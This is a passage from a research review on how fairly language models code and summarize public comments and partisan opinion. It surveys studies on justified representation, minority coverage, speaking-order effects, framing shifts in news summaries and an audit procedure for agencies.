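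These results are useful mainly as history. The models are several generations old, and the measure captures how closely a summary's language resembles each group's text, not whether the summary states the group's position correctly. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's three-sentence summaries were fairer than its one-sentence ones. Putting a definition of fairness in the prompt reduced failures on the election tweets from 73 to 67 percent, but the remaining shortfall was spread less evenly across the groups. Researchers still haven't settled on one standard of fairness. *Less Is More?* (2025), which uses some of the same measures, accepts either equal or proportional representation as fair.

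### Justified representation

Justified representation, a concept from the mathematical study of voting, is a more precise version of the guaranteed mention. If a summary of $n$ people's opinions contains $k$ statements, any group of at least $n/k$ people who share a view is entitled to one statement. With 1,000 people and ten statements, a group needs at least 100 members.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, give a definition that also works when a statement can represent someone partly. Let $u_i(q)$ be how well statement $q$ represents person $i$, and $v_i(W)$ how well the best statement in the summary $W$ represents that person. The summary fails if there is a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, and a statement $q$ that it left out, such that

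$$\min_{i \in S} u_i(q) > \max_{i \in S} v_i(W)$$

In other words, the omitted statement represents every member of the group better than anything in the summary represents any of them.

The 50 people who favor local control have no claim under this rule. A ten-statement summary could cover only support and opposition and still satisfy it. The same summary would fail the proportional standard, because local control would get none of the space instead of at least 4 percent. The summary would need 20 statements for the 50 to have a claim, and 50 statements for the 20 opponents who object only to the exemption for retired police officers to have one. In a ten-statement summary of ATF's 388,000 comments, a view would need 38,800 supporters to have a claim.

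The rule also allows a summary to misrepresent how common each opinion is. Nine statements for the 330 opponents and one for the 620 supporters would satisfy it, provided each side accepted at least one statement as its own. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, therefore proposes balanced justified representation, in which every statement stands for about the same number of people. Its follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), explains that the space given to each opinion then reflects how many people hold it.

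For the gun comments, six statements would represent 600 supporters and three would represent 300 opponents. That leaves 20 supporters, 30 opponents and the 50 who favor local control to share the tenth statement. Giving it to local control would be sensible, since that is the largest leftover group, but the balanced rule doesn't require this either, because no 100 of the leftover people share a view. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds a diversity requirement. With that requirement, a statement favoring local control could replace the tenth statement if the tenth nearly repeated an earlier one.

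Justified representation is a good minimum standard for a short report on the main positions, but it can't protect small groups unless the report is much longer.

### DeliberationBank

These standards help only if someone can measure what real summaries cover. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which analyzes 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule, argues that ordinary accuracy scores can look good without showing whether the output represents the public's comments. DeliberationBank, a collection introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), addresses this with people's judgments of whether summaries reflect their own views.

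The researchers wrote ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans each wrote an opinion, making 3,000 opinions in total. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B then wrote 750 summaries from different numbers of opinions.

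Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5. They judged how well it represented their own perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

It would take too long for people to rate every summary against every opinion, so the researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, it predicts how a person with that opinion would rate the summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model the researchers tried, reached only about 0.20. A correlation of 0.48 is too low to tell whether a particular person would feel represented, but averages over many opinions are more dependable.

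The trained judge then scored summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall averages ranged from 0.55 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, but leveled off at about 100.

To test coverage of minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about AI in people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. The first was to ask the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The second was to look for opinions with unusual content. A program converted each opinion into an embedding and compared how crowded its surroundings were with those of its 20 nearest neighbors:

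$$\text{outlier score} = \frac{\text{average density around the neighbors}}{\text{density around the opinion}}$$

A score well above 1 means few other people wrote anything similar. The researchers took the highest-scoring 10 percent of opinions within each side of the tariff question. For the AI question, they first grouped the opinions by topic. They also applied the method to the original 300 opinions on each of the ten questions. The table gives the gap in representativeness, which is the average representativeness score for other opinions minus the average for minority opinions.

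| Minority opinions | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer thinks most people disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 | Not tested |
| Unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only about 0.001. For unusual content, all 18 models had similar gaps across the ten questions, from 0.031 to 0.040, so choosing a better model of that generation would not have solved the problem.

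The gaps are consistent but fairly small. The researchers had extended the original 1-to-5 rating scale to include the comparisons, and the judge's 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of that extended scale. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the original scale, and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points. These averages could hide a few people whom a summary left out altogether.

Part of the gap for unusual opinions may come from the judge. It learned from human ratings, in which unusual opinions were rare by definition, and it may give them lower scores whatever the summary contains. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because the opinions in those groups were no more unusual than the rest. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries would test this directly.

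The two methods also identified different people, with less than 10 percent overlap. Some people who thought they were in the minority had expressed common opinions, such as being unsure what tariffs would do. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Neither group is quite like the 50 people who favor local control, who share a recognizable position different from both main sides. Even a proportional summary would represent unusual opinions less fully than common ones, so a gap is evidence of unfairness only under a standard stricter than proportionality.

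### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

Each speech in a parliamentary debate has a known speaker, so researchers can check whose contributions a summary includes. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) did this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. They chose these years because the Parliament still published official translations then, which let them test the effect of language.

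Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 (4B) summarized each debate. Another model, Qwen3, then read only the summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said. A program compared the reconstruction with the original speech and scored the match from 0 to 1. The score is low if a summary omits a speaker or credits the speech to someone else. Three experts checked Qwen3's work for 30 speakers and judged it accurate and complete 96 percent of the time.

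Speaking order had the largest effect. The table gives the scores the study's regression predicts for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate. The model summarized the whole debate at once for the "one step" columns, and for the "structured" columns it used a longer method that Cunningham and colleagues designed to treat speakers more equally.

| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Structured: start | Middle | End |
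|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When summarizing in one step, the Claude models covered early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 had much less of this problem.

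Speakers of languages with less text online also received poorer coverage, most clearly from the Claude models. This happened even when the model worked from the official English translations, so the translations may have lost information. Language had a smaller effect than speaking order.

After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models covered speakers from left-of-center parties more fully than other speakers. The difference was mainly in how much the summaries left out; they didn't misrepresent the other speakers more often. Phi-4 showed the same pattern with the structured method. Its one-step summaries left out too many people for the researchers to compare parties. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which found a similar tilt in summaries of social media opinions by GPT-2, BART and T5, models from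 before the chatbot era.

This is some of the best evidence of partisan skew in summaries, but it doesn't establish the cause. The regression adjusted for when people spoke but not for the length or content of their speeches. If left-of-center speakers made more concrete proposals in these debates, a neutral summarizer might also have included more of their material. The debates are also 20 years old and much more formal than public comments.

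In a consultation, the equivalent of speaking order is the order in which the program lists the comments. If it lists them as they arrive and a campaign sends its letters in the last week, a summary that covers the middle of the list poorly could cover one party's views worse than the other's. Shuffling the comments is an easy way to prevent this. The DeliberationBank study found no effect of order when GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 or 1,000 short opinions, possibly because most opinions in a large collection have near-copies elsewhere in the list. Rare views don't, so whether the summary includes them may still depend on where they appear.

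### Structured summaries

The simplest remedy Cunningham and colleagues tried was to tell the model to give equal attention to all speakers. This didn't reduce the effect of speaking order for any model, and it lowered GPT-5's coverage, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle of a debate.

Their structured method worked better. The model first summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then writes one summary each of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches, and uses these four summaries to write the debate summary.

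As the table shows, the method made coverage more equal for all five models, although party and language differences remained. When the researchers skipped the intermediate step and combined the speech summaries directly, Phi-4's predicted score rose to 0.55 for the last speaker but stayed at 0.08 for speakers in the middle. Summarizing summaries can therefore make omissions worse unless the program also organizes the material.

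The method takes 30 requests to the model, instead of one, to summarize a debate with 25 speeches. With it, the Claude models also covered the earliest speakers less fully than before. Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure readability, only coverage, so it's unclear whether readers would find these summaries harder to follow.

### Counting positions before writing

An agency that has already coded the comments can give the model the counts and tell it to describe every position above a certain size. With a minimum of 2 percent, the gun summary would have to mention local control, and a short program could check that it did.

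*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Huang and colleagues (2025) had models work out how common each opinion was before writing. According to the review, this improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but less reliably in smaller ones, which sometimes had trouble counting.

Giving every position that passes the minimum its own sentence makes the summary longer and its style flatter. If 30 positions pass and each gets 12 words, the list takes 360 words and reads more like an inventory than an explanation. Putting the smaller positions in a table would keep the main text readable. Any coding errors also carry over into the summary. The model that coded 30 of the 50 local-control comments as "oppose" would leave only 20 under local control, which is exactly the 2 percent minimum,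 and one more error would remove the position. Counting also can't recover a view that has no theme in the codebook.

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) uses a program to sort opinions into groups and draw a small sample from each, so that the model reads fewer opinions but in the same mix as the whole collection. The researchers report that the summaries reflected the range of opinion better instead of overemphasizing the majority. A 10 percent sample of the gun comments would contain five about local control, enough to show that people hold this position but perhaps not all their reasons for it.

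### Belief-level aggregation

Aghaebe and colleagues keep the writing model from deciding what a summary includes. They tested their method on film reviews, where critics often disagree. One model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about a fixed set of aspects, such as the plot, the script and the performances. A formula then combines these records into one description of critical opinion, and a model turns the description into sentences.

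The formula looks for the description that disagrees least with the reviews taken together:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

where $K_i$ is the set of opinions in review $i$, $d$ measures how far a possible description $\omega$ differs from it, and $f$ combines the distances. If several descriptions are equally close, the method averages them.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same models all the reviews and had them combine the opinions while writing, a method called Fusion-of-N. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. "Coverage" is whether the summary included the important and disputed opinions, and "contrast" is whether it made the disagreement clear.

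| Model | Coverage: combined while writing | Coverage: combined first | Contrast: combined while writing | Contrast: combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The method helped the two Llama models, but it made GPT-5's summaries less clear about disagreement. GPT-5's summaries also became less like those written by the film site's staff, which suggests some loss of readability. The method might benefit an agency that has to run a small model on its own computers, but an agency with access to a strong model has little reason to use it.

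Aghaebe and colleagues didn't test political text, and their method might not transfer well. If the formula simply adds up the distances, the closest description is the majority's view on each aspect. For the gun law, "support" would differ from the views of 380 commenters and "do not support" from those of 620, so the method would choose "support" and leave out the disagreement. To avoid this, it would have to keep the proportions. The fixed list of aspects also works like a codebook, and it would need a separate entry for local control. A model did the scoring, and the only human check was the researchers' own reading of summaries for 50 films.

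### An audit of representation

Another option is to produce several summaries and measure which one represents people best. De and colleagues developed an audit of this kind for deliberative events, where members of the public discuss an issue and question experts. Participants propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer, so a moderator normally picks 5 to 15 of them.

The audit looks for the largest group of people who would all be better represented by the same omitted question. If this group has $c$ members, then

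$$\alpha = c \times \frac{k}{n}$$

with $k$ questions and $n$ participants. A value of 1 or more means that a group large enough to deserve a question didn't get one, and lower values are better. De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 past sessions on American democratic reform and on AI. The averages below are calculated from their results for each session.

| How the questions were chosen | Average $\alpha$ | Sessions with $\alpha$ above 1 |
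|---|---|---|
| At random from participants' questions | 1.25 | 12 |
| By the moderator at the event | 1.10 | 6 |
| By GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.82 | 3 |
| By GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0 |
| By an optimizing program, from participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

GPT-4o wrote new questions that combined several people's concerns, while the optimizing program picked the most representative set of existing questions. Even an average attempt by GPT-4o did better than the moderators. Choosing the best of 100 attempts improved the result further without making the questions longer, but it required 100 requests.

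Comparing the last two methods, De and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's questions were more coherent and better written than the participants' own, which were uneven and sometimes contained several questions at once. But using participants' own questions lets them recognize their words, which may increase their trust in the process.

The audit estimated which questions participants preferred, rather than asking them. It used embeddings to measure how similar each question was to the one the participant had proposed. This method is reasonable for questions but riskier for opinions, because two comments on opposite sides of a gun law can use nearly the same words.

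A summary can also score well while omitting a minority position. If a ten-statement summary of the gun comments omitted only local control, the position of 50 people, $\alpha$ would be 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5. That is better than GPT-4o's average attempt.

### The Habermas Machine's critique round

None of these methods asks the people themselves what the summary missed. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does. It helps small groups find common ground in the following steps:

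1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting formula picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several candidates.
4. The members rank the candidates and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements in light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

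*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments took place in spring 2023 and used a version of Chinchilla, an early DeepMind model. The advantage was modest: *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI statements.

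*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the critique round, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, perhaps because people who feel left out have the most to object to.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) cautions that this influence is an average across the experiments and isn't guaranteed for any one group. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes that AI and human statements did not differ significantly in whether they included the minority position.

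The main drawback is the time it takes participants. Each question takes a group about 15 minutes, and everyone has to stay for the second round, whereas most people who comment on a regulation never hear from the agency again. Small groups can also still miss rare views. If the 1,000 gun commenters met in random groups of five, about three-quarters of the groups would contain nobody who favored local control.

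A statement of common ground also has a different purpose from a summary. It succeeds if people endorse it, and an easy way to win endorsement is to leave out what divides them. The philosopher Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, objects that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. An official deciding on a gun law needs to know about the disagreement as well as the common ground, so an agency could use the critique round alone, publishing a draft summary and asking commenters what it had missed. One reply from a supporter of local control might be enough to get that position added.

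## How summaries change the tone and framing of partisan opinion

A summary can mention a position and still misreport it. The table shows five ways this can happen, using invented comments on the gun law.

| Change | Comment | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Softened intensity | "I will go to jail before I register my rifle." | "One commenter had reservations about registration." |
| Lost reason | "I oppose this because the nearest deputy is 40 minutes from my farm." | "One commenter opposed the law." |
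| One side's vocabulary for the other's view | "Leave my rifle alone. I've done nothing wrong." | "One commenter opposed common-sense gun safety." |
| Wrong attribution | "My neighbor calls this law tyranny. I think it will save lives." | "One commenter called the law tyranny." |
| False middle position | "Ban these rifles completely. Half-measures won't stop a shooting." | "Commenters favored moderate restrictions that respect gun owners' rights." |

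A summary can soften a comment or drop its reason without adding anything false. But an official who read only these summaries wouldn't learn that one gun owner plans to disobey the law, or that the farmer might accept it if the county hired more deputies. A false middle position usually appears when a model merges comments. If half the writers want a ban and half want no law, none of them asked for "moderate restrictions," even though that sounds like a fair compromise.

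### The study of neutrality in news summaries

Most research on these changes uses news articles. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, studied 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and concluded that models' summaries leaned toward the Democrats. Their 2024 preprint of the same title explains the method. Four models summarized each article three times: once from a Democratic perspective, once from a Republican one, and once with no political instruction. The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the Republican ones. The harder two sets are to tell apart, the more alike they are, so the researchers used the difference in accuracy as an index:

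$$P = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Democratic vs. default}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Republican vs. default}}$$

A negative value means that the default summaries are more like the Democratic ones. The table gives the index in percentage points.

| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.3 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Guns | −5.2 | −1.1 | −9.5 | +1.3 |
| Healthcare | −6.1 | −2.8 | −4.1 | +0.8 |
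| Immigration | −5.7 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −3.0 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −0.5 |

Eighteen of the 20 values are negative, but the index doesn't measure how a summary differs from its article. If the articles already used more Democratic language, an accurate summary would too. The models may also have written exaggerated Republican summaries, which would be easy to distinguish from any ordinary text. The results therefore show which partisan version the default summary resembles, but not whether summarizing caused the resemblance. All four models are several generations old.

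Vijay and colleagues also measured word choice by subtracting each word's frequency in the Democratic summaries from its frequency in the Republican ones. On abortion, "reproductive" and "access" were typical of the Democratic summaries and "mother" of the Republican ones. On immigration, the typical Democratic words were "comprehensive" and "reform", and the Republican ones were "security" and "fence". The same calculation could show whether a consultation summary describes one side's view in the other side's words, though the word lists should preferably come from real commenters instead of models imitating them.

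The overlap in this vocabulary between different models averaged about 40 percent for Democratic words and about 37 percent for Republican ones. The overall averages, 55 and 52 percent, are higher because they include each model's perfect overlap with itself.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) avoids slanted source material by giving models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles in random order. Llama 3 summaries leaned moderately to the right, and larger Gemma 3 models leaned further right than the smallest one. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but the largest was slightly right of center. Summaries by language models therefore do not all lean Democratic.

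### Stance before and after summarizing

A more direct method is to classify the political stance of an article and of its summary, then compare the two. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) did this with 500 articles and six systems, including GPT-3.5. The stance changed in more than half of the summaries.

Some of those changes were probably classifier errors. XSum is a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. For 38 percent of the summaries, the classifier labeled the article as left and the summary as right. A single sentence probably gave the classifier too little text to judge, since BBC staff are unlikely to have reversed the slant of so many articles.

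Liu and colleagues also built a system to preserve the author's perspective. It drafts the whole summary at once, then refines it in steps. At each step, a classifier compares the draft's stance with the article's, and the program adjusts the draft to bring them closer. The system preserved the stance in 54 to 55 percent of summaries, depending on the collection, compared with 49 to 54 percent for the best alternative. Telling other models to preserve the stance had mixed results. It raised Llama 2's success rate on one collection from 43 to 52 percent but lowered Vicuna's from 53 to 46 percent.

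The largest recent test, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), examined summaries that the public can get with a click. In February and March 2026, the study collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, using the AI assistants in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the tone and stance of every article and summary.

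The summaries toned down anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it, and added anger to only 2 percent of the others. They also weakened partisan stances, some more than others. The table gives the share of articles whose summaries were more neutral toward the party than the original.

| Stance of the article | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
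| Critical of Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Critical of Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% | 23% |

On average, summaries were most likely to drop praise for Republicans and least likely to drop criticism of them. Xia and colleagues read a small sample and concluded that this is at least partly due to how the articles were written. Articles often praise through selective emphasis, which is easily lost in a summary, while criticism is often the main point. Articles critical of Republicans tended to focus entirely on that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans.

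But this doesn't fully explain Edge's results, since all three browsers summarized the same articles. Edge introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6 percent of articles favorable to Republicans but only 1.9 percent of those favorable to Democrats. This suggests that Edge treated the two kinds of article differently.

Which side's articles were neutralized more often also depended on the issue. On immigration, the summaries neutralized 36 percent of right-leaning articles and 16 percent of left-leaning ones. On guns, they neutralized 28 percent of right-leaning articles and 36 percent of left-leaning ones, although guns was the issue with the strongest Democratic lean in the study by Vijay and colleagues. There were only 162 articles on guns, so that difference is uncertain.

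Summaries can also make a text sound harsher. Xia and colleagues examined summaries that had become more fearful or negative than the original texts and found that the models had often kept the criticism but dropped the context or hedging around it. One article said Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley and her supporters, but the summary said he had made none. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission, than summaries written by people, so even a calm summary may not be neutral.

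### What factual checks miss

An entailment check tests whether each sentence in a summary follows from the source. It should catch a false middle position and some wrong attributions, but a summary can pass even if it weakens a comment or leaves out its reason. For example, if someone writes "I oppose this because the nearest deputy is 40 minutes from my farm", the summary "One commenter opposed the law" would pass, even though it omits the reason.

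Xia and colleagues ran a check of this kind with GPT-5.5. The articles supported 88 percent of the sentences in Edge's summaries, 83 percent in Comet's and 77 percent in Chrome's. Although Edge's summaries were the most accurate, they also toned down anger most often, in 73 percent of angry articles.

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, found the same gap in a test of moral language. In their example, an article reports that campaign groups strongly condemned an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but loses the condemnation. The researchers had three models summarize 60 articles. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3 70B kept an average of 5.9 of the words that human annotators had marked as morally charged. When the prompt listed those words and asked the model to keep them, the average rose to 10.0.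 One entailment score hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.37, so it did not reflect the large increase in moral language.

Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in each article and rated how well the summaries preserved them. The average rating rose slightly, from 3.15 to 3.33 out of 5. Liscio and colleagues warn that their method can add moral language to neutral passages.

Summaries need a separate check for wrong attribution. In a sample of 880 sentences from the browser summaries, an annotator found attribution errors in 51, or about one in 17. Many were minor. The mistake happens when one person makes one claim, another person makes a second, and the summary attributes both claims to both people. In a consultation, such a summary could present a police association and a gun-owners' group as agreeing on everything either wrote.

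Common automatic scores barely detect this. Cunningham and colleagues showed this with an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts. One speaker supports the plan, one calls it a waste, and one would rather buy pastries. They scored several summaries with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and then scored each speaker separately, as in their tests on parliamentary debates.

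| Summary | Whole text | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Supporter and opponent swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that reversed two people's positions scored higher than an accurate paraphrase when the whole text was scored at once. Scoring each speaker separately put the paraphrase ahead, but only by 0.06. A person or a capable model should therefore check who said what instead of relying on the score.

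### Summaries of ordinary people's words

The results from news may not carry over to consultations. A news article is professionally edited, names its sources, and is usually much longer than a comment. In the browser tests, models summarized one article at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a model merges thousands of opposing comments, which is where false middle positions are most likely. Comments are also often angrier than articles, so a model may have more to soften.

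The closest evidence on text from ordinary people is mostly not about politics. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama models changed the framing of the original in about 15 percent of cases, and summaries by the small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5 percent. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so models may tone down enthusiasm as well as anger.

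A summary can also make someone sound more extreme. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines summaries of interviews about people's lives, including their experiences of racism and violence. According to the researchers, one summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a person who had expressed none. In a political consultation, a mistake like this could discredit both the speaker and their cause.

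Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied writing and editing rather than summarizing. In their experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness were much more likely to take a neutral position. The researchers also had three newer models edit student essays on self-driving cars. The edits often removed parts of the student's own voice, such as anecdotes and colloquial language, but roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language.

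One of these edits reversed a student's reasoning. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, but removed the "perhaps".

The people whose views a summary describes are in a good position to judge it. The neutrality ratings collected for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* come with each rater's own opinion, so researchers could compare ratings from, for example, people who want the country to accept more refugees and people who don't. This comparison could show that one side considers a summary fair and the other slanted, which a high average could hide.

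### What models write when they comment themselves

DOCKET, the November 2026 collection of rulemaking comments, shows the kinds of arguments that models tend to produce. Spangher and colleagues gave several models proposed rules from 558 rulemakings, asked for feedback, and compared the responses with the comments people had submitted. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Share of claims that | Human comments | GPT-5 mini |
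|---|---|---|
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with a commenter when both had addressed the same point. Most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labor unions. GPT-4o mini, for instance, agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with unions 38 percent. GPT-5's results were more even, ranging from 61 percent agreement with unions to 68 percent with industry.

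Part of the gap comes from subject matter. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, but they still agreed with them more often than the models did. Telling a model to write as a labor advocate didn't close the gap.

These models wrote their own feedback without seeing the public's comments. A model that summarizes comments works from the actual arguments, so it may keep the values, experiences and outright opposition that GPT-5 mini rarely produced unprompted. But if the same tendencies appear in its summaries, "withdraw this rule" could become "revise this rule", and a worker's account of an injury could become a point about reporting requirements. Agencies should test for these changes, since nobody seems to have measured them in summaries of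 rulemaking comments.

### When a cooler summary becomes a distortion

A plain summary helps an official who is deciding on a rule see what people object to and why, which is harder to find in a page of insults. Calmer language can also make readers more willing to consider a view. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), some participants analyzing comments from online forums screened out those that seemed to be in bad faith. They might have considered the arguments if they had seen them without the sneering.

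*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* similarly argues for turning personal stories into structured arguments, because institutions often give more weight to formal reasoning. This could help people who know a problem well but don't write like lawyers. The paper also stresses that decisions should reflect the experience of the people they affect, so the structured argument has to keep the experience that supports it.

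Suppose someone opposes a law by writing, "You idiots will get my mother killed. She lives alone, and the nearest deputy is 40 minutes away." A fair summary would be, "One commenter strongly opposed the law because her mother lives alone, 40 minutes from the nearest deputy." This removes the insult but keeps the position, its strength and the reason. The summary "One commenter asked the government to consider rural police response times" is just as polite, but it turns opposition to the law into a request for an amendment.

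Officials sometimes need to know how strongly people feel, because strong feeling can show that people will refuse to comply or that no compromise on offer would satisfy them. A summary can report this in calm language, for example by stating that 40 commenters said they would not register their rifles. The summary is misleading if reading the original comments would lead the official to expect a different public reaction.

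Softening can also distort the comparison between sides, even when each change looks harmless. Suppose supporters and opponents of a law each send 100 furious comments, and a model tones down 25 from supporters and 50 from opponents. The reader sees 75 furious comments from supporters and 50 from opponents, and may conclude that supporters care more about the law.

Links to the original comments let readers check a summary's tone. Participants in *Disentangling Threads* wanted any AI summary to appear alongside the source text, not replace it. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, a tool that summarizes what people said at council meetings and cites the underlying comments. Among 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt their own voice was heard in local government rose from 28 to 46 percent after they used the tool, but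 their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed.

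## How to audit a model's coding and summaries

An audit compares a model's codes and summaries with what people find when they read the same responses. Each kind of error needs its own test. Suppose an agency has received 40,000 comments on a gun law, 24,000 from supporters and 16,000 from opponents, and wants a language model to code and summarize them. It could audit the work in this order:

| Step | Failure it catches |
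|---|---|
| 1. Fix the codebook and prompt in advance | Picking a prompt for the totals it produces |
| 2. Draw a random sample, with extra cases from each side and from rare codes | Too few examples to reveal errors on a small side or a minority position |
| 3. Have two people code the sample blind | Human codes that drift toward the model's |
| 4. Report recall and precision for each code and side | Partisan skew behind a good overall score |
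| 5. Swap party names and run the model again | Codes that depend on who is speaking |
| 6. Compare models, prompts and repeated runs | Results that hang on an arbitrary choice |
| 7. Read the "none of the above" responses | Themes missing from the codebook |
| 8. Trace each claim in the summary to its responses | Invented, miscounted or misattributed claims |
| 9. Ask people from each side whether the summary states their view | Omissions, lost reasons and slanted wording |

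### Fixing the codebook and prompt

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample by hand and revise the codebook where it proves unclear. The coders can then do the same with texts on which several models disagree. The researchers would drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreements may only show that it follows instructions badly.

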